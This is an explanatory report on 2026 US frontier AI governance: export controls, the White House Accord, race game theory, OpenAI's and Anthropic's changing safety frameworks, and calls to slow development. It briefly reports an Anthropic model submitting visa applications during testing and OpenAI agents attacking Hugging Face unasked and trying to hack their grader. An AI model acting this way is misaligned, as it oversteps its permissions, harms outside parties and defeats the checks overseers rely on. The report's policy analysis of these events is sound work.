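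The agencies finished the voluntary framework at the beginning of August, roughly on the order's schedule, but did not publish it. Public knowledge of it comes mostly from people who described it to Ramkumar (2026) for *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. The framework covers only closed American models that are among the best at hacking. These probably include models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, might not have to submit theirs. Industry executives said that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone later found a safety problem.

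The exemption for open models is hard to justify on security grounds, because developers cannot recall these models once they are released. It makes more sense in the diffusion race, where American open models compete with free Chinese ones. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not say for certain which models it covered or whether companies could share them with allied governments for testing.

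### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his administration's term for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it. Microsoft, which the White House had invited to the May ceremony, did not. The signatories promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by their boards. These commitments are voluntary, though the White House was considering making them binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown that month, so the accord did not ask companies to slow down.

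The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the accord. In October it told companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that this first action was prompted by an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during testing. The task force issued its instruction within two weeks of the accord, whereas California's legislature took two years and went through a veto before incident reporting became law. But the penalty for ignoring a state law is known, and nobody outside the government knows what happens to a company that ignores the task force.

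The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies agreed to several. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance.

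The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible aim after the visa applications. But the companies set their own standards, and the deadline for auditors covers only hiring them. No date has been set for finishing an audit, so the companies could meet every deadline before an outsider has examined any model.

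### Less control, or less predictable control?

Over the summer, critics who usually disagree described the system in much the same words. The left-leaning Center for American Progress called it de facto licensing, as did Lee (2026) in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called it a "licensing system in disguise", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the order had created involuntary approval from the start.

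Government control therefore increased for the three leading developers of closed models. President Biden's order, since revoked, required companies to report safety test results, but Biden never took a model away from its users. Other companies still face very little control, because the framework exempts open models and may not cover Meta or SpaceX.

The control is also much less predictable than a published rule. Anthropic had tested Fable with the government's help and still lost it without notice. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approach an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks PYMNTS quotes from Politico. He blamed officials for dismissing the risks and so not hiring the experts they would need.

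Frazier and Rozenshtein were right that the government would improvise, but it did so with an order in force. The postponement in May doesn't fully explain this. If Trump had signed the draft on May 21, the agencies would have had until July 20 to design the framework, so it might well not have existed when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic or when OpenAI held back GPT-5.6. The draft also wasn't a clear rule. The NSA's threshold would have been classified, and the draft set no deadline for its decisions and gave companies no right of appeal.

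The administration could reply that improvising worked quite well. Officials faced a new kind of danger, acted within days and withdrew the controls when they thought the danger had passed. Anthropic lost 19 days and OpenAI lost 12, less than either the 30-day or the 90-day window. A formal licensing system might have been slower.

But a company can plan for 30 days before a launch, but not for losing a product that hundreds of millions of people may use. Foreign customers especially now know that the US government can cut them off on a Friday evening. Stratfor argues that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. If so, anyone who opposed the May draft because of China has more reason to oppose the restrictions. Anthropic has asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe models through a transparent process based on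 technical evidence, which would be stricter than the May draft and easier for companies to work under.

An American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada sued in June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The case might have clarified what the department can do, but Lutnick withdrew the controls within weeks, which probably left the court with little to decide. The department has not given up its claim that it can require a licence for access to a model.

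## Safety testing and commitments when companies compete

AI developers test their own models for dangerous abilities, whether or not a government asks them to. The leading ones also publish safety frameworks, which describe the tests and the company's planned response if a model turns out to be dangerous. Even where state law requires a framework, each company writes its own. In 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to lower its safeguards if a rival built or released a dangerous model without comparable ones. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards were not ready. Both companies argued that one careful developer achieves little if the others are careless.

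### A game between two companies

In this hypothetical example, two companies must each choose whether to develop a model carefully or fast. The payoffs below are invented and measure how good each outcome is for the companies, not for the public. The company's own payoff comes first.

| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Company goes fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

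If the rival is careful, the company gets a payoff of 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If the rival goes fast, the company gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. Going fast is better either way, and the rival faces the same choice, so both go fast and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a law imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that goes fast. Going fast then yields 2 against a careful rival and −1 against a fast one, while being careful still yields 3 and 0, respectively. Both companies therefore choose to be careful, and each gets 3. They are better off with the law than without it, so a company that really feels trapped in a race should welcome a rule that binds everyone.

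If the rival is abroad, the law doesn't apply to it. The company at home still does best by being careful, because of the penalty, but the rival goes fast because its payoff is then 4 instead of 3. Compared with having no law, the home company's payoff falls from 1 to 0, the rival's rises from 1 to 4, and the rival is no more careful than before. This is the strongest form of the race argument, and people can make it in good faith.

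This result depends on the payoff of 4 for getting ahead of a careful rival. Suppose that payoff is only 2. A company facing a careful rival now prefers to be careful too, so both being careful is an equilibrium, meaning neither company gains by changing its choice alone. Both going fast is also an equilibrium, because a company that slowed down alone would still drop from 1 to 0. The companies need some reason to trust each other to reach the better outcome, where both are careful.

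A law that binds only one of the companies can supply that reason. The penalty keeps the domestic company careful, and the foreign rival, knowing this, gets 3 by being careful and 2 by going fast. Both companies are therefore careful when the prize for getting ahead is 2, but if the prize is 4, the rival goes fast and wins under the same law.

Several things could shrink the prize. Customers might abandon a company they catch cutting corners, a possibility that *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes in its model of a race. With the payoffs above, a company that expected a more than one-in-four chance of being caught and losing everything would rather match a careful rival than try to beat it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines a promise by developers to give away much of any enormous profit, which makes winning less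 valuable. Winning is also worth less if going fast endangers the winner. With an even chance of a disaster that left the winner with nothing, a prize of 4 would be worth 2 on average.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the national race, partly for this reason. They think people who favour racing underestimate its dangers and overestimate what the winner gets. They also argue that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. The table above can't show that effect because it treats the two choices as independent.

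### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats safety as a sliding scale instead of a choice between careful and fast. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down.

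The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know:

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own.** Every team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1.
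- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks.
- **Everyone knows everything.** The most capable team wins, and its safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, up to 1.

The following risks of disaster come from putting sample values into the formulas. When *μ* is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as raising its capability from the lowest possible level to the highest. When *μ* is 10, capability matters ten times as much.

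| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

The exact percentages apply only within the model, but the direction of each effect is informative. Disaster is more likely when teams are hostile to each other and when the technology rewards shortcuts. More competitors usually raise the risk too. However, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. Surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know more about where they stand in the race. Real developers are probably closest to the last column, since public rankings show them every month how far ahead or behind they are.

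The last column also gives the race argument some support. If the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, then a bigger American lead, from chip controls for example, lets American companies take more precautions. But the leader in the model uses its whole lead for safety, because it gains nothing by winning more easily. A real company could use its lead to win more customers or get even further ahead.

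The model is also very simple. It has one winner and one possible disaster, and it assumes that precautions always slow a team down. But some safety work probably helps sell the product, since businesses don't want an AI system that ignores instructions.

### Later models and an experiment

*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers who ignore safety move faster and save money, but raise their own risk of a serious setback each time. Whether society needs to restrain them depends on the size of that risk and on how soon someone can win. Under some conditions, a rule against cutting corners does more harm than good because the risks are small and everyone benefits from faster progress.

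*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two newer models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry among more companies moves its resources from safety towards speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies share the risk of a disaster. They race forever if the risk is low and don't race at all if it is high enough. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

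Companies that have agreed to slow down need to know whether the others are slowing down too. This seems to contradict Armstrong and his colleagues, who found that ignorance makes teams safer, but the teams in their model choose only once and have no agreement to keep.

The 2026 paper adds a distinction between three reasons why a company might go too fast: it may care more about the near future than the distant one, ignore the danger it creates for others, or want to beat its rivals. Only the last is a race, so a company with no competitors could still hurry for the other two reasons, and a law or treaty that ended the competition would leave them in place.

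People also seem to behave roughly as the theory predicts. In the experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last choice. Their general appetite for risk alone did not explain the pattern. The players were not running companies, so this is only modest evidence about OpenAI or Google, but it suggests that developers trying to catch up are the ones to watch.

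### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It could release a model only if the rating was medium or below with safeguards in place.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced those ratings with two levels of capability. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model with "High" capability makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI can release such a model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promised to halt development of any such model until it had worked out suitable safeguards.

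This may be no looser than the old limit, because the old rating also took account of safeguards. OpenAI could have released a very capable model in 2023 if it had found a way to make the model safe. Both versions leave OpenAI to decide what is safe enough. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone they choose, can overrule it, subject to the board.

The clause about rivals is a clearer change. If another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the reduction won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the reduction publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

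OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unsafe system raises the danger everyone already faces and limits how much harm OpenAI can prevent. If anyone can get help with a bioweapon from another company's model, the argument goes, strict safeguards on ChatGPT protect fewer people. Because this argument is about the extra harm one more model does, it would apply even to a charity with no interest in winning.

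But the argument is weaker when several companies use it, because each company's claim that its own contribution is small can be true while together they make dangerous help much easier to find. OpenAI promises to stay safer than the rival, which it says is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". This prevents OpenAI from becoming the worst, but how careful it has to be still depends roughly on how careful the world's least careful developer is.

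Fortune (2025) reports that critics singled out this clause and also objected that OpenAI no longer had to test whether its models could spread disinformation. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm and that it would address persuasion through its usage rules. That change has no obvious connection with competition, though it did reduce the testing required. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach, so the clause is presumably still in force.

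### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If a model in training became too capable for the company's security measures, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training" until they were good enough.

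A footnote made this much less firm. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces the history of this exception. The 2023 version allowed it only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly malicious actor close to causing a global catastrophe, and the next version broadened it. OpenAI's clause is stricter in one respect, because it applies only once a rival has built or released a dangerous system.

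On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It promised to keep its existing safeguards whatever other companies did, but turned the stronger ones it thinks future models will need into recommendations for the whole industry. These include security good enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a model. In the current version (2026), the company says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

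Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both of which concern models able to automate the work of large teams of top researchers:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant.
- **Every competitor is careful.** If all the others with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until it is at least as safe as they are.

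Anthropic's promise for when it is ahead closely matches what the leader does in Armstrong's model when all capabilities are public. But leads in AI are short, and Anthropic requires "clear evidence" that it has one, so this promise may rarely apply. A single careless competitor, in China or anywhere else, is enough to cancel its other promise. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, but it did not promise to.

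Anthropic calls its main reason a "collective action problem". It says that if it paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and it would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, one executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument differs from OpenAI's because it depends on what happens to the company that falls behind. It also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leaders, a belief that suits Anthropic's interests.

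Anthropic also admits that "this situation has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. This fits the view of the race as a constraint, although Anthropic was acting on a constraint it expected to face.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change: its tests were too ambiguous to prove that a model had crossed a threshold, the federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and the highest level of security might be impossible for any company to reach alone. The last reason would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean a very expensive pause.

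The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Williams and Freund are more forgiving, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they fault Anthropic for letting people believe the old promise was binding. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without becoming more open in return, whereas Anthropic agreed to publish regular reports on its models' risks.

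They also argue that if the race is a collective action problem, Anthropic should be campaigning for strong regulation. The company has supported state laws and paid for a campaign for safety rules, but its own draft federal bill was weaker than one already before Congress.

### Changing a threshold just before reaching it

Small changes to safety commitments can matter as much as the well-known ones. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to adopt to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic explained that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. The explanation is reasonable, but the timing suggests that the company may have narrowed the standard to one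 it could meet.

Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026. Since July, the threshold is no longer crossed if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would be without them but overall progress stays at its usual pace. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and has found this hard to define, which is probably true. The threshold also determines when the two promises to delay apply, so a company under pressure would have a reason to set it high.

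### Late reports at Google and xAI

Google and xAI signed commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks and be open about how they applied them. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 and published its first, rather thin safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google said in its defence that the release was experimental and that it would publish a full report when the model was generally available, but members of the public were already using it.

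xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and said it would finish it within three months. It missed that deadline and published the final version in August. In the meantime, on July 9, it released Grok 4 without a safety report, which followed about six weeks later. An adviser to the company said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI had little to gain by keeping the results back, and a missing report can't have saved it much time in any race.

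Google, by contrast, has expanded its framework. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a third version that September, covering more kinds of risk, and Google updated it in April 2026. A company can therefore expand its promises while being slow to publish reports showing that it has kept them. California's SB 53 now requires such reports, so a gap like Grok 4's would break the law.

### How much time is left for testing

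The best-known evidence on testing time is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI allowed six months of testing for GPT-4, released in 2023, but gave some testers of its o3 model less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's new framework appeared shortly after such reports. The reports rely on unnamed people and describe particular testers, so they don't establish how long testing took overall.

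Releases had become more frequent. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists systems for which the company had published safety findings. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o1 about four months later. o3-mini, the research agent deep research and GPT-4.5 came out between January 31 and February 27, 2025. Counting releases exaggerates the speed-up because not all of these were major advances, but each could do something its predecessors couldn't. A year later, the industry as a whole was releasing about two frontier models a month.

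OpenAI now starts with automated tests, which score a model against thresholds set in advance. If the model stays below them, the internal advisory group can decide that no further testing is needed. OpenAI reserves slower work, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or trials in a biology laboratory, for cases where the group wants more evidence. This uses experts' time sensibly, provided the automated tests identify the models that need closer study.

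Anthropic's experience suggests that safety testing may not keep up with new models. By early 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so those tests could no longer show that a model was safe, nor could they show that it was dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Automation doesn't solve this problem, because the cells and people in a laboratory are no faster than before.

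A company may test less often so that it can test more thoroughly. In October 2024 Anthropic moved its full assessments from every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had led its staff to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. The longer interval works only if models don't change much within six months.

AI companies still mostly decide when outsiders check their work. OpenAI promises independent evaluation of a model's capabilities if it decides that the model needs deeper testing and a suitable tester is available. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months but must submit it to outside reviewers only in certain cases, for instance if the model is "highly capable" and the company has cut a significant amount from the public version of the report. Since April 2026, the trust that oversees Anthropic can also demand a review. The reviewers have 30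 days to comment, and Anthropic can release a model without waiting for them. Government testers have also examined some models, but what they examined and for how long is mostly secret.

### Reasons to hurry without a race

Shorter testing and more frequent releases are what one would expect if companies were racing. One would also expect them for other reasons.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What it leaves unexplained |
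|---|---|---|
| Competition | OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote their rivals' behaviour into their frameworks | Why Anthropic changed its policy before any rival had forced it to |
| Revenue and investors | A finished model earns nothing until customers can use it, and investors want growth | Why companies sometimes hold back a finished model |
| Faster development | OpenAI says that advances in reasoning let it improve models without as much new training | Why safety reports came out weeks after the models |
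| Better automated tests | OpenAI has built tests that can keep up with frequent releases | Why some outside testers had so little time |

Of the reasons to hurry, revenue is the hardest to separate from competition. A company with no rivals would still want to sell a finished model soon, but it could wait a month because its customers would have no alternative. Investors add to the pressure with or without rivals. The 2026 paper on the speed of frontier AI would count impatience for revenue as discounting, and no agreement between companies would remove it.

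Faster development is a good explanation for why companies release models more often, but a poor one for why they test each model less. If a company can improve a model in two months, it can spend a third month testing it. It may skip that month because of competition, or because it thinks the model is only slightly more capable than the last one and needs only a light check.

The frameworks are the strongest evidence that competition matters, because the companies had no need to mention rivals if rivals didn't affect the decision. They are evidence of what companies want permission to do, but they don't show that a rival's release has ever led either company to remove a safeguard.

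Competition can also improve safety. Anthropic hoped that its first policy would start a "race to the top", and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. To keep its models from helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic built filters that block dangerous questions and answers. It put them into use in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost, and some competitors then introduced similar filters. Being careful did not put companies at a disadvantage in this case, probably because the filters were cheap and few customers noticed them. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopts at a similar cost, but it does not commit to delaying a model to do so.

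### Models that companies held back

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model, saying it needed more time for safety tests, and then released it in early August. The delay lasted less than a month, but it came while Chinese companies were publishing strong open models, and American companies say they fear China most in that part of the market.

Anthropic's decision not to sell Mythos to the public is a bigger example. The public could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable, so Anthropic was giving up sales without having a long lead. In the simple game, a company in that position goes fast. However, the White House was also limiting access to Mythos, so the restraint wasn't entirely voluntary. Anthropic also delayed its next model that November, during the debate about slowing down.

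An earlier case comes closest to the invented payoffs. Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for more safety testing and partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became a household name. By the time Anthropic released Claude the following March, the race was under way. Anthropic lost the early chatbot market, much as in the example where the careful company gets 0 and its faster rival gets 4. But it was back among the leading developers within about two years, so the advantage of going first was large but not permanent.

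## The calls to slow down in autumn 2026

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked every leading AI developer, including his own company, to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed within hours. President Trump refused because he wanted to stay ahead of China. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model, and OpenAI called for limits that all developers would observe.

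### Amodei's first essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) at the end of a bad week for the industry. On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post that drew 172 million views, according to Mok. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put his own estimate above 10% within ten years.

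Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

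Amodei called his proposal "pacing" and said it did not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous ones was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believed that with current models, an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

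His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, so Amodei asked the government for a waiver.
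3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only by the length of their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he wrote that those projects would take the risks American companies were avoiding, and that if they got away with it China could "militarily dominate democracies". He therefore wanted to keep export controls on chips.

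In November Amodei wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, which is less than the year or two he hoped to gain. To gain that much time without falling behind, the United States would need export controls that lengthened its lead, or China would have to slow down as well.

Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey China. That is a little unfair, because Amodei says that Chinese developers might lose control too. Bauschard's stronger objection is that if Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage, they might act before that happened, for example against Taiwan. Lengthening the American lead to allow more time for safety could then cause the conflict it was meant to prevent.

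### Trump's answer

*Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and that Musk also agreed with the call. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated support too. Many of their employees supported them, since 1,134 people at AI companies had signed a letter in July asking the government to develop ways of pacing AI.

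Reporters asked Trump about the proposal on September 13 at his golf resort in Ireland. He said that the United States led China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were warning of "things that won't happen". The next day he called the whole thing "a hoax" in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also reports Trump's view that the country needed only one safeguard, a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

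After companies had spent years citing China to fend off rules that officials proposed, the president used the same argument to turn down limits that the companies themselves had requested. This is some evidence that he believes the race argument, since he kept making it after several of the country's leading developers had stopped asking him to. But the industry was divided. Huang, who sells chips to nearly all the developers, dismisses the risks as overblown, and David Sacks attacked Amodei's proposal the day after it appeared.

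Trump asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason to disbelieve them. It is at least as good a reason to believe them, because executives who ask for rules that could ruin them are probably frightened of something. The request is suspicious only if they expect to do well under the rules.

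Sacks called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were trying to shape rules that would hold back newer ones. He wrote that if the established companies' unreleased models were so frightening, those companies should slow down on their own and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, because they faced enormous lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

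A few days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made his best-known remarks on the subject, saying that if China pulled away from the United States in AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Amodei cited Bessent in the essay and agreed that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, which is the main premise of the race argument. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reports that by early October Bessent was criticising AI "alarmism" but also saying that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable. Congressional leaders said that something should be done but had no firm plans.

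### Motives

Suspicion also came from people who want more regulation. Dave Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning that race. It had just posted two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a $30 trillion market. Karpf observes that Amodei, though very worried, did not delay the share sale.

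Whether a slowdown protects the leading company depends on what it limits. A ceiling on how capable models may become would let rivals catch up, while a limit on how fast each company may improve would keep everyone roughly in place, which favors the leader. Amodei asked for limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Evaluators and audits also cost a small company proportionally more. So the suspicion is reasonable, although it doesn't explain why Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, agreed so quickly.

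Trent calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. Warning that your product may soon be able to take over the internet does advertise its power, and the essay appeared about two months before the share sale. But Coxon wrote of his former colleagues' fears that "This is not a marketing stunt", and said that executives tone those fears down for the press. He had just accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, so he was unlikely to be promoting the company.

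Amodei's second essay partly answers Sacks's point about lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces extracts in which Amodei says that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from liability, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws than Congress does. A company looking for legal cover would have asked for the opposite. But the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October was much weaker than what Amodei asked for in November. Anthropic's lobbying in 2027 will be better evidence of its motives than either document.

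Amodei had made it easy for Beijing to dismiss his plan as a Cold War script, because he said openly that he wanted the United States to stay ahead and to keep its best chips from China. From Beijing's side, the offer was to cooperate on safety and remain in second place. A Chinese leader could not easily defend that at home, even though China would gain something from cooperating, since a botnet that took over the internet would affect China too.

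### The delay of November 30

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He still thought stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". But Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and main stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would be longer if the work had not gone well enough by January.

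Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make models more capable to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in the previous months. It had also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and limited its own staff's use of one model until it had tested the model further.

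Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps to build its successor. The effect is probably modest, since researchers can keep using the previous model and lose only the new one's extra help. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of more than 60 days, over four times as long as Anthropic's.

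Amodei's outline for legislation had five parts: risk assessments, compulsory testing by the government or testers it licenses, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The pacing rule would block the training or use of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. The SAFE AI Act, which members of Congress had outlined that month, contains similar ideas. Amodei also backed three bills aimed at China, which Mowshowitz identifies as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

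Amodei called six weeks a "very substantial" delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of progress would have taken about twelve weeks in 2025, which supports Amodei's view. The real loss is smaller, because Anthropic continued its smaller experiments and expects them to make up some of the time.

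Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, but investors did not seem to think that a six-week delay would make the company lose its position.

### What outsiders can check

People outside Anthropic cannot see when it starts a training run. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, one reader asked whether the company might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. That is plausible at a company where researchers resign in public, but relying on employees to speak up cannot replace records of training runs.

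Anthropic has not named the delayed model or given a launch date, so nobody can compare its progress with an earlier plan. The public also cannot see which projects the 100 employees are working on, or whether a new model is really held back for its first 14 days. Release dates are public, but a company can delay a release for many reasons.

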